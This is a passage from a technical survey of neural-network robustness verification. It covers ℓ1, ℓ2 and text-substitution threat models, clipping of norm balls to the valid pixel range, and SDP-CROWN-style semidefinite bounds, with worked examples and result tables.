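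A limited search found no later verified accuracies for ordinary ℓ1 balls. The nearest later work is *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025), which propagates bounds over the ℓ0 ball and over an asymmetrically scaled ℓ1 ball. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) covers ℓp balls in general, but uses CROWN's relaxation of each activation. Chiu and colleagues derive the activation bounds from the ball itself, as Simplex Verify does, but for ℓ2 changes. Smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, gives a different kind of certificate. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) computes this average exactly for ℓ1 changes. Its guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, so it can't replace a proof about a given ReLU network.

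### Word and character substitutions

Verifiers used a simplex for text before they used one for ℓ1 balls. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who may make up to δ substitutions in a sentence, either synonyms or typing errors. Let x₀ be the vector that represents the original sentence, and p₁, …, p_M the vectors of all sentences with a single substitution. The input set is

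x = x₀ + δ Σ zₘ(pₘ − x₀), with z in the simplex of dimension M.

The factor δ lets the simplex cover several simultaneous substitutions. Substitutions at different positions change different parts of the vector, so their effects add up. The sum of δ changes equals their average multiplied by δ. The encoding needs only M + 1 vertices, whereas the number of altered sentences grows exponentially with δ.

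But the scaled simplex also contains points where a single word has moved δ times as far as any synonym would take it. Suppose a substitution at one position can raise a preactivation by 5, at another by 2, and at each of 18 others by 1. Three substitutions can raise it by at most 8. The scaled simplex allows 15, three times the largest single change, and a box that lets all the words change at once allows at least 25. If the attacker may replace all 20 words, the true maximum is 25, but the scaled simplex allows 100. The encoding is therefore better suited to small numbers of substitutions.

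Huang and colleagues use the simplex only to compute the intervals of the first layer, and use interval arithmetic for the later layers. These bounds are very loose for ordinary networks, so they trained networks to keep them tight. On short film reviews with up to three typing errors, they could check every alteration, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. A network trained against attacks was 74.9% accurate under attack but only 25.8% accurate under the exhaustive check. The network trained on the interval bounds reached 73.1% under the same check. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training. With synonyms, which allow far fewer alterations, the two networks were much closer under the exhaustive check, at 74.6% and 76.5%.

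In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in the text, each with one of up to eight similar words. The median film review in their data has 10³¹ variants. They encode each word's permitted substitutes as the smallest box that contains all their vectors, rather than as a simplex. A box is the natural choice when the substitutions don't share a budget, but it can fit the vectors of one word's substitutes badly, so they train an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors before the verifier computes the boxes. Without this layer, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

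With this layer and training on the interval bounds, they certified 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. A search for adversarial examples left 75.0% correct, so only 0.8% of the reviews remained undecided. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. When the same architecture was trained in the ordinary way, the method certified only 0.1%. Training can evidently make up for a loose encoding, if the verifier's user is free to retrain the network.

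Singh and colleagues trained their text networks to resist attacks, but not to be easier to verify. Their input set is the bag-of-words simplex described earlier, which lets the attacker replace a dish's recipe with any text but not change its photograph. A large image network computes a vector from the photograph. Because the photograph is fixed, the verifier can treat this vector as a constant and has to handle only the final classifier, which has about 1.8 million parameters. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work as replacing only a very small subset of words, which is true of Huang and colleagues but not of Jia and colleagues.

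The results below, on 2,164 test images, are for three networks trained with different weight on attacked examples. Both verifiers took 0.08 seconds per example.

| Accuracy on unaltered data | Under attack | Triangles | Simplex Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.3% | 84.7% | 17.9% | 42.2% |
| 87.3% | 84.5% | 8.0% | 32.8% |
| 92.3% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

For the most robust network, using the hull more than doubles the number of examples proved robust, but half of those that withstand the attack still have no proof. The tasks differ too much to rank this verifier against the interval methods. However, the gap between the number of examples proved robust and the number that withstand the attack is far wider here than for a network trained to be verified.

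The encoding also restricts the architecture. Singh and colleagues started from the best published model for this dataset but replaced its BERT text vectors, which depend on word order and context, with bag-of-words averages. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had already certified BERT against synonym substitutions by smoothing, which applies random substitutions to the text and combines the model's answers. This method needs no access to the network's weights, but its guarantee covers the combined classifier, not BERT alone.

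## Norm balls cut off by the valid pixel range

The ℓ1 encoding lets any pixel change by up to ε, even if this takes its value outside the valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, valid images lie in the box [0, 1]ⁿ, and an attacker can only use the part of the norm ball inside this box. Verifying the whole ball is still sound, but it may fail because of points that aren't valid images.

The ℓ∞ ball and the valid pixel range are both boxes, so their intersection is also a box, in which pixel i ranges from max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε). Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that the pixel range matters most for ℓ1, because the commonly used radii are much larger (12 for ℓ1, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞). An ℓ1 radius of 12 would let a single pixel move 12 times the distance from black to white. The pixel range also affects small radii if many pixels start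 at a limit. For example, most pixels of a digit image are exactly black, and lowering any of them takes the image outside the valid range.

Verifying the whole norm ball, including points outside the pixel range, can widen the gap between attacks and proofs. Attacks normally produce valid images, so they won't find a failure that occurs only outside that range. But no relaxation, however tight, can prove robustness over the whole ball if it contains such a failure. This may account for some of the undecided images in the previous section.

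Other cases may be undecided because the attack was too weak. According to Croce and Hein, earlier ℓ1 attacks, including SLIDE, project a proposed change onto the ball and then clip it to the box, which leaves part of the allowed ℓ1 distance unused. Suppose x₀ = (0.9, 0.5), ε = 0.5 and the proposed change is (1, 0.6). Projection gives (0.45, 0.05), and clipping reduces this to (0.1, 0.05), which uses only 0.15 of the allowed 0.5. Projecting exactly onto the intersection gives (0.1, 0.4), which uses all of it and takes about as long to compute. With exact projection and a better search, the measured accuracy of two published CIFAR-10 networks at radius 12 fell from the reported 54.0% to 46.8% and from 59.6% to 7.6%. Exact projection accounts for only part of these drops, because the new attacks also choose their steps differently and restart several times.

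### Spending an ℓ1 budget

To maximise aᵀx, pixel i should rise if aᵢ is positive and fall if it is negative. Let rᵢ be the room it has in that direction, which is 1 − x₀ᵢ for a rise and x₀ᵢ for a fall, and let tᵢ be the size of its change. The largest deviation from aᵀx₀ is then the maximum of

Σ |aᵢ|tᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ rᵢ and Σ tᵢ ≤ ε.

A greedy procedure solves this problem.

1. Sort the pixels by |aᵢ|, largest first.
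2. Change each pixel by its full room until the budget no longer covers the next one.
3. Spend what remains on that pixel.

No other choice gives a larger sum, because moving budget to a pixel that has a larger coefficient and can still change never lowers the sum. Croce and Hein prove this for attacks, where a is the gradient of the loss. Their printed proposition orders the coefficients from smallest to largest, although the proof sorts them correctly. A verifier that followed the printed order could underestimate the deviation and certify a network that isn't robust.

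Suppose a = (3, −1, 2), x₀ = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and ε = 1. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, which adds 0.3. The third rises by 0.5 and adds 1. Lowering the second pixel by the remaining budget of 0.4 adds 0.4, so the maximum deviation is 1.7. The printed order gives 1.5, which is too low. The maximum would be 3 over the ball alone and 1.8 over the box alone. The first pixel can fall by 0.9, and the minimum lies 2.9 below aᵀx₀, compared with 3 for the ball and 4.2 for the box. The verifier has to compute the two directions separately because the clipped set isn't symmetric about x₀.

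The same deviation is the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

ελ + Σ rᵢ max(0, |aᵢ| − λ).

Here λ is the penalty per unit of budget. Setting λ = 0 gives the deviation over the box alone, and setting it to the largest |aᵢ| gives the deviation over the ball alone. Any value in between also gives a sound bound, and λ = 1 gives the exact value of 1.7 in the example.

The benefit of intersecting the ball with the box depends on how many inputs the function has. Suppose ε = 12, the coefficients come from a standard normal distribution and the pixel values are uniform on [0, 1]. For a first-layer neuron with 48 inputs, such as a 4 × 4 filter over three colour channels, the average deviation is about 30 over the ball, 19 over the box and 15 over the intersection. For a function of all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 45 over the ball, 1,200 over the box and 36 over the intersection. Adding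 the box therefore helps most in the first layer, where the ball alone can give wider intervals than the box alone.

The worst change also affects more pixels than it does over the ball alone, where it affects only one. Croce and Hein calculate that at ε = 12 it affects about 25 values of a random image, or roughly 2ε, because a value can move by one half on average before it reaches the limit of the valid range. Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations per function, which is still few compared with a backward pass.

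### One multiplier for the ℓ2 ball

For an ℓ2 ball, the budget constraint becomes Σ tᵢ² ≤ ε². Fix some λ > 0 and consider

Σ |aᵢ|tᵢ + (λ/2)(ε² − Σ tᵢ²).

The added term is non-negative for every permitted change, so the maximum of this expression over 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ rᵢ is an upper bound on the deviation. The expression splits into one quadratic per pixel, and each is largest at

tᵢ = min(rᵢ, |aᵢ|/λ).

Raising λ shrinks the changes, so bisection can find the λ at which Σ tᵢ² = ε². At that λ, the added term is zero and the bound is exact. If moving every pixel with a nonzero coefficient by its full room still satisfies the ℓ2 constraint, the box alone determines the answer and no multiplier is needed. Croce and Hein use a similar one-multiplier argument for their exact ℓ1 projection.

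In the example with ε = 0.5, the change in the first pixel again stops at 0.1. The other two pixels share the remaining squared budget of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, which gives λ ≈ 4.56 and changes of about 0.22 and 0.44. The maximum deviation is 1.395, compared with 1.87 for the ball alone and 1.8 for the box alone. The smaller of those two bounds, 1.8, is sound but nearly 30% too high.

Bisection finds only an approximate λ, so the verifier must report the upper bound at that λ rather than the value at the computed change. At λ = 5, the changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give a value of 1.30, which is below the true maximum. The upper bound at the same λ is 1.40, which is sound and almost exact.

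### The number of vertices

Fast concretization doesn't imply a short list of vertices. Let every pixel of a 784-pixel image be at 0.5 and let ε = 1. At each vertex of the intersection, two pixels have moved to a limit and the rest are unchanged, which makes 1,227,744 vertices, against 1,568 for the ℓ1 ball. For a grey CIFAR-10 image and ε = 12, the number is about 10⁶⁷. (The convex hull of an ℓ0 ball is an intersection of the same kind, as *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* proves.)

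With so many vertices, an exact simplex encoding is impractical, and the neuron hull no longer has a single upper bound, just as over a box.

This problem does not arise for some images. If every pixel is black and ε ≤ 1, the permitted changes are the non-negative ones with sum at most ε, which form a scaled simplex with only n + 1 vertices. More generally, a simplex encoding stays exact if, in each direction, each pixel either cannot change at all or can change by at least ε without leaving the valid range. The verifier only has to delete the columns of M that point out of the box. Deleting these columns is still sound when other pixels can change by an amount between 0 and ε, and for a digit image it removes many invalid inputs from the encoded set.

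Extra vertices appear when a pixel has some room to move in a direction, but less than ε. Suppose ε = 0.35, one pixel is at 0.9, and all others have at least 0.35 of room in both directions. The box cuts off one vertex of the ball and replaces it with 2(n − 1) new ones, where this pixel rises by 0.1 and one other rises or falls by 0.25. Shortening the pixel's column in the encoding from 0.35 to 0.1 would make the proof unsound, because the resulting set would leave out these new vertices.

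### Keeping both constraints

Instead of listing vertices, a verifier can store the pixel limits and the budget separately. Let pᵢ be the amount by which pixel i rises and qᵢ the amount by which it falls. Then

x = x₀ + p − q, with 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 − x₀ᵢ, 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ and Σ(pᵢ + qᵢ) ≤ ε

describes the intersection exactly. This is a constrained zonotope, but because it has only one linear constraint, the greedy procedure can replace the usual linear program.

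With more constraints, approximate bounds may do nearly as well as exact ones. Koller and colleagues compared the two on 45 aircraft collision avoidance problems. Exact bounds reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.58 to 276.98, while the average time per problem rose to 823 seconds. These networks have far fewer inputs than an image classifier, so the result may differ for images.

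Separate constraints also suffice for bounding activations. An affine function gᵀx + c is a valid upper bound on the ReLU output max(0, wᵀx + b) over the input set exactly when it is at least 0 and at least wᵀx + b everywhere on the set. The verifier can check each condition with one concretization, so for any coefficients g it can find the smallest valid c with two greedy runs and then improve g by gradient steps.

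Return to the ℓ1 example with ε = 1, and let a neuron have the preactivation 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃, where δ = x − x₀. Two greedy runs confirm that

h ≤ 0.85(1 + δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃)

holds on the intersection. The true output at x₀ is 0, and the table shows the largest output that each relaxation allows there.

| Input set | Preactivation interval | Triangle | Neuron hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | [−3, 3] | 1.50 | 1.50 |
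| Pixel box | [−4.2, 1.8] | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Intersection | [−2.9, 1.7] | 1.07 | 0.85 |

The improvement from 1.07 to 0.85 requires coefficients that aren't a multiple of the neuron's weights. Chiu and colleagues describe a similar effect in SDP-CROWN, which combines an interval with an ellipsoid for the preactivations. They note that the smaller combined set may not tighten a bound whose slope comes from the interval. Their input sets are whole balls or ellipsoids, without a pixel range.

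### Several norms at once

If an attacker can choose between faint noise over the whole image and a few strong changes, the input set is the union of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ and an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁, with a separate proof for each ball. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) asked what two such proofs imply for the norms in between.

If an affine classifier is robust over both balls, it is also robust over their convex hull, because the inputs with a positive margin form a half-space, and a half-space that contains both balls contains their hull. The largest deviation of aᵀx over the hull is the larger of ε₁‖a‖∞ and ε∞‖a‖₁, which are the largest deviations over the individual balls.

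This formula gives the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull. A ball of radius r fits if r‖a‖₂ never exceeds the hull's deviation. Scale a so that this deviation is 1. Then |aᵢ| ≤ 1/ε₁ and Σ|aᵢ| ≤ 1/ε∞, so a lies in an ℓ1 ball cut off by a box. Its Euclidean length is greatest when as many coefficients as possible equal 1/ε₁ in magnitude. If ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, there are ε₁/ε∞ of them, the length is 1/√(ε₁ε∞), and therefore

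r = √(ε₁ε∞).

Croce and Hein prove the general result for p > 1 by examining the faces of the hull. If neither ball contains the other, the radius is ε₁/(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q), where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dimension n does not appear in this formula.

The hull can contain a much larger ℓ2 ball than the union does. For 784 pixels with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.316, but the union contains one of only 0.105. The ratio of the two radii can reach about 3.8 for 784 inputs and 5.3 for 3,072. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the same geometry to justify training against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks alone. With an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the union contains one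 of only 0.22.

A ReLU network is affine only within regions where no neuron switches on or off. If both balls lie in one such region, the hull does too, and the two proofs certify the larger radius. Otherwise, an adversarial example may lie in the hull but outside both balls, so the proofs guarantee only the smaller radius. A verifier can use the hull as its input set and concretize with the simple deviation formula, but the simplex encoding doesn't help because the hull has 2n + 2ⁿ vertices.

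Croce and Hein used the result to design a training method that pushes the boundaries of the affine regions, and the decision boundaries, away from each training image in both norms. The table gives accuracies for the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Their radii are 1, 0.3 and 0.1 on MNIST, and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the best result from ten other training methods on the same architecture.

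| Dataset | Unaltered | Under attack | Verified | Verified, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| German traffic signs | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

Existing verifiers produced these proofs for each ball separately, so the hull theorem influenced training but not verification. The alternatives mostly fail because a proof of robustness in one norm guarantees little in another. One MNIST network, trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, had a verified accuracy of 95.6% in that norm and 0% in ℓ1, even though it still classified 96.4% of the images correctly under ℓ1 attacks. The new method provides its guarantees at a lower ordinary accuracy, 53.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 76.7% after standard training.

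## Euclidean balls, ellipsoids and affine images

An ℓ2 ball is not an affine image of a simplex or a box, so verifiers must handle Euclidean perturbations differently. Concretization over the ball is exact, but interval-based activation bounds must hold over a box of preactivations, whose corners, in n dimensions, can be √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

### Geometric and functional loss

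In 2026, Chiu and colleagues distinguished two sources of looseness. Let Z be the set of preactivation vectors a layer can produce, and let c hold the coefficients of its ReLU outputs in the backward pass. The verifier encloses Z in a set Z̃ that it can describe, then searches for an affine function gᵀz + h that stays below Σ cⱼ max(0, zⱼ) everywhere on Z̃.

Geometric loss occurs because Z̃ contains points outside Z. Functional loss occurs if the best affine function the method can construct has a lower minimum over Z̃ than Σ cⱼ max(0, zⱼ) does.

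α-CROWN has no functional loss over its box. Where cⱼ is negative, it uses the upper edge of the triangle, which meets the ReLU at the worst point, zⱼ = u. Where cⱼ is positive, slope 0 gives the true minimum for an unstable neuron. A better line over the same box would therefore not raise the minimum over that box, and the verifier needs a smaller set.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A Euclidean ball limits a sum of squares, so a relaxation with variables for squares and products can represent this limit directly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed such a relaxation for ReLU networks. It uses the fact that h = max(0, z) exactly when

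h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² ≤ hz.

The relaxation introduces separate variables for z², hz and h² and arranges them in a matrix G with rows (1, z, h), (z, z², hz) and (h, hz, h²). For a real neuron, G has rank one. The relaxation drops this rank condition, which is not convex, and only requires G to be positive semidefinite. This means that vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP).

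Richard Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when this relaxation is exact for a variant in which the attacker looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the output within a distance ρ of a target. For one hidden layer, the relaxation is exact under certain conditions on ρ and the weights. For several layers, it is usually loose.

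The relaxation can have a gap even for a single neuron. Suppose the input is −1 and the output must be within ρ = 0.75 of a target of 1. The nearest suitable input is 0.25, at a distance of 1.25, but Zhang's geometric form of the relaxation gives only about 1.15. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) derives exactness conditions for a related relaxation, including for a single layer with an ellipsoidal input set.

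The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the matrix for a layer of n neurons has about n² entries and the solution time grows roughly as n³. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) restricts the rank of the matrix, which makes the problem non-convex but never loosens the relaxation. Chiu and colleagues tested this method for *SDP-CROWN*. On an MNIST network with 994 neurons and an ℓ2 radius of 1, it verified 53% of 200 images, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 54%. However, it took about 18 minutes per image, and they could not run it on their larger networks.

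### The linear bound in SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's backward pass and slopes g, and changes only the offset h. Chiu and colleagues derive the new offset from the dual of a semidefinite program, but a direct argument gives the same formula. Suppose the preactivations lie in a ball of radius ρ around the origin.

1. For each neuron, let φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ, gⱼ, 0). Then cⱼ max(0, zⱼ) − gⱼzⱼ ≥ −|φⱼ||zⱼ|, because the left side is (cⱼ − gⱼ)zⱼ for positive zⱼ and gⱼ|zⱼ| for negative zⱼ.
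2. For any λ > 0, |φⱼ||zⱼ| ≤ ½(φⱼ²/λ + λzⱼ²), because the right side minus the left is half a square.
3. Over the ball, Σ zⱼ² ≤ ρ².

Adding up the neurons gives

Σ cⱼ max(0, zⱼ) ≥ gᵀz − ½(λρ² + ‖φ‖₂²/λ).

Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust λ by gradient steps together with the slopes. This adds one parameter per layer. The best value is λ = ‖φ‖₂/ρ, which makes the offset −ρ‖φ‖₂.

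If the ball has centre ẑ instead, φⱼ becomes min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λẑⱼ, gⱼ + λẑⱼ, 0) and ρ² becomes ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂².

For the earlier 784 neurons with preactivations zᵢ = xᵢ over the unit ball, intervals gave the upper bound ½Σxᵢ + 392, whose maximum over the ball is 406. With the same slopes, every φᵢ is −½, so SDP-CROWN replaces the constant 392 with ½√784 = 14. This lowers the maximum to 14 + 14 = 28, which is exact. For the two-neuron network over the unit disc, the lower bound on the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ improves from 0.09 to 0.5, which is also the true minimum.

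For a ball around the origin, the interval-based offset is −ρ‖φ‖₁, so SDP-CROWN reduces the offset by a factor of ‖φ‖₁/‖φ‖₂. This factor ranges from 1, when only one φⱼ is nonzero, to √n, when all the |φⱼ| are equal. Chiu and colleagues prove the result for a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at the origin, and show that no other offset is better in this case for the given slopes. One passage of the paper gives the improvement as at least √n, which the theorem does not support. The theorem also applies only to the offset. In the example with 784 neurons, the offset falls by a factor of 28 but the final bound by a factor of only 14.5.

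Away from the origin, the formula can be worse than the triangle relaxation. For example, a neuron whose preactivation z lies between 1 and 3 is always on, so its output h equals z. For slope 1, the best λ is ¼ and the formula gives h ≤ z + 0.125, while the interval alone gives h ≤ z. The enclosing set is exact here, so all of the error is functional loss. An extension of SDP-CROWN therefore intersects the ball with the box of intervals, using one more multiplier per neuron.

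### Propagating balls and ellipsoids

To use this bound in later layers, the verifier needs a ball that contains their preactivations. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix W multiplies it by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. So if the preactivations of one layer lie within ρ of ẑ, those of the next lie within ‖W‖₂ρ of W max(0, ẑ) + b.

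The formula Chiu and colleagues print for the centre multiplies the input by the weight matrices but leaves out the activations between them. Whenever a preactivation of the centre is negative, a verifier that used this formula could miss points that the network reaches.

A ball fits badly if some preactivations vary much more than others, so SDP-CROWN can also propagate an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Suppose the layer's input lies in such an ellipsoid with half-axes sᵢ, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries sᵢ. The verifier computes the new ellipsoid in three steps.

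1. It computes the half-width of each preactivation, aⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ²sᵢ²).
2. It divides row j of WD by aⱼ and computes the spectral norm κ of the result.
3. It uses κaⱼ as the new half-axes.

This ellipsoid is κ times as wide as the smallest box around the layer's preactivations. For m neurons, κ ranges from 1, when the rows of WD are perpendicular, to √m, when they are all parallel. The ellipsoid cuts off the corners of that box only if κ < √m.

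Take W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) and the unit disc as the input set. The true image is a tilted ellipse with an area of 3.14. The box has half-widths of 0.71 and 1.58 and an area of 4.47. Here κ is about 1.20, so the ellipsoid has half-axes of 0.85 and 1.90 and an area of 5.08, more than the box. Their intersection has an area of 4.26. (The paper gives the half-axes as 0.55 and 1.94, but 0.55 can't be right because the first preactivation reaches 0.71.)

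SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images on the network of about 65,000 neurons, compared with 47.5% for the crude baseline, and took 73 seconds per image. Attacks gave an upper bound of 72.5%. On the MNIST network with 994 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image. GCP-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with additional linear constraints, verified 41% but took 173 seconds per image.

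Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks to keep the product of the spectral norms small, which lowered their accuracy considerably. One of their convolutional MNIST networks has a product of 1.14 and classifies 87.5% of the images correctly. The same architecture without this regularisation reaches 98.5%, but its product is 1,132. If a verifier multiplies the spectral norms of this second network, a ball of radius 0.15 around an input can grow to a radius of 170 at the output, which is far too large for the verifier to prove anything.

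### Keeping the affine image

An ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinates can't represent which preactivations vary together. For example, three neurons over the unit disc could have preactivations z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₁, with the margin 1.6 − h₁ − h₂. The third neuron doesn't affect this margin, though it may affect another class's score. The true minimum of the margin is 1.6 − √2 ≈ 0.19.

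Intervals give h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.11. SDP-CROWN does no better with the same slopes. The first and third rows of W are equal, so κ is √2 and the ellipsoid is a ball of radius √2, which also gives a constant of 1. The constant cannot be smaller because the ball contains the point (1, 1, 0), where h₁ + h₂ = 2.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraint that a layer's preactivations z equal Wx + b for some x in the ellipsoid enclosing the layer's input. If the input set is an ℓ2 ball or an ellipsoid, this describes the first layer's preactivations exactly. The constraint changes the set over which the activation bounds must hold, whereas absorbing the affine map into the first layer's weights leaves the results of bound propagation unchanged.

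The derivation of the SDP-CROWN offset needs two changes. Each neuron gets its own multiplier λⱼ in step 2, and step 3 needs an upper limit σ on Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² over the affine image. Every point of the image has the form z = ẑ + WDv with ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, so this sum equals vᵀMv, where

M = DWᵀ diag(λ) WD.

The limit σ is valid exactly when σI − M is positive semidefinite, that is, when σ is at least the largest eigenvalue of M. For a CIFAR-10 image, M has 3,072 rows and columns and may be dense. It also changes with every update of the multipliers, so enforcing the condition exactly is too slow.

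The three-neuron example can be solved by hand. With λ₁ = λ₂ = λ and λ₃ = 0, M is λI and σ is λ. The constant falls from 1 to 0.71, and the bound on the margin rises to 0.19, which is the true minimum. SDP-CROWN in effect sets σ to ‖WD‖₂² times the largest multiplier, which is 2λ here because ‖WD‖₂ includes the third neuron even though its multiplier is zero.

### Scaled diagonal dominance

Affine-image SDP-CROWN replaces the semidefinite condition with one that is easier to check. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is larger than the largest row sum in which the off-diagonal entries count with their absolute values. The rows may also be rescaled by positive numbers tᵢ, so the verifier computes

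γᵢ(M) = max(0, Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (tⱼ/tᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|)

and takes the largest γᵢ as σ. Gradient steps adjust the tᵢ together with the other parameters.

If all entries of M are non-negative, the smallest σ that any scaling allows equals the largest eigenvalue. If some entries are negative, it can be larger. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of 3, but the smallest σ is 4, which makes the constant about 15% larger. The gap grows for dense layers. With 784 inputs, 784 neurons, independent standard normal weights and equal multipliers λ, the largest eigenvalue is about 3,100λ, but the row sums are about 18,300λ, which makes the constant about 2.4 times as large.

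Convolutional layers suit this condition better. The entry of M for two input pixels can be nonzero only if some position of the filter covers both. With 4 × 4 filters, each pixel's row of M has at most 49 nonzero entries out of 784 for a digit image, one for each pixel in the 7 × 7 neighbourhood centred on it. The GPU implementation computes only these entries.

The full theorem also uses the intervals and the axis-parallel ellipsoid. Let pⱼz + qⱼ be the triangle's upper line for neuron j, and let S be the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Theorem 1 of Chiu and colleagues states that, for any slopes g, any multipliers λⱼ > 0, τⱼ ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0, and any scalings tᵢ > 0,

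Σ cⱼ max(0, zⱼ) ≥ gᵀz + h

holds wherever z lies in the box, the ellipsoid and the affine image at once, with

h = −Σ τⱼqⱼ − ½[η + maxᵢ γᵢ(M) + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)],

M = DWᵀ(diag(λ) − ηS⁻²)WD,

φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ + τⱼ(1 − pⱼ) − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + τⱼpⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0).

The weighted sum of the ReLU outputs never falls below an affine function of the preactivations. The multipliers τ measure how much the bound relies on the intervals, and η measures how much it relies on the ellipsoid. The verifier can choose all these parameters freely, since poor choices only loosen the bound.

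The two older bounds are special cases of the new one. If λⱼ is η divided by the square of the ellipsoid's half-axis j, M vanishes and the SDP-CROWN bound remains. If the λⱼ approach zero and η is zero, some choice of the τⱼ reproduces α-CROWN's lines. With the best parameters, the new bound is therefore at least as tight as either older bound over the same box and ellipsoid. In the dense layer with random weights, for example, the verifier can use the ellipsoid instead of the row sums.

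Affine-image SDP-CROWN also optimises the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, because a smaller set may not tighten a bound whose slope comes from the intervals.

### When the exact set is not enough

Let both rows of W be (1, 1) and let the input set be the unit disc. Then z₁ = z₂ = x₁ + x₂, and the true image is the line segment from (−√2, −√2) to (√2, √2). Both neurons have the same output, so h₁ − h₂ is always 0.

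The box around this segment is the square [−√2, √2]². The factor κ is √2, so SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid is a disc of radius 2. The disc passes through the corners of the square, so it removes none of it. Both sets contain the point (0, √2), where h₁ − h₂ = −√2, so the geometric loss is √2 with or without the ellipsoid.

The affine image removes this loss, but Theorem 1's best lower bound for h₁ − h₂ is still −1/√2 ≈ −0.71. With the best slopes, ½ and −½, the first neuron contributes ½|z₁| and the second −½|z₂|. These contributions cancel on the segment, but the formula for φ replaces the positive one with 0, so the remaining error is functional loss.

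α-CROWN also gives −0.71. It uses h₁ ≥ ½z₁ and h₂ ≤ ½z₂ + 0.71, and the backward pass then substitutes x₁ + x₂ for both preactivations, which cancels them. The exact set thus brings no improvement in this example. The minimum over the box, −√2, also overstates α-CROWN's error by a factor of two, because the verifier constructs its lines over the box but concretizes the result over the input set.

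### Results on networks without regularisation

Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on five networks whose products of spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132. The table gives verified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations, with the average time per image in brackets. "Under attack" is again the upper limit on verified accuracy set by attacks.

| Network | Radius | Under attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branch and bound |
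|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) |
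| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) |

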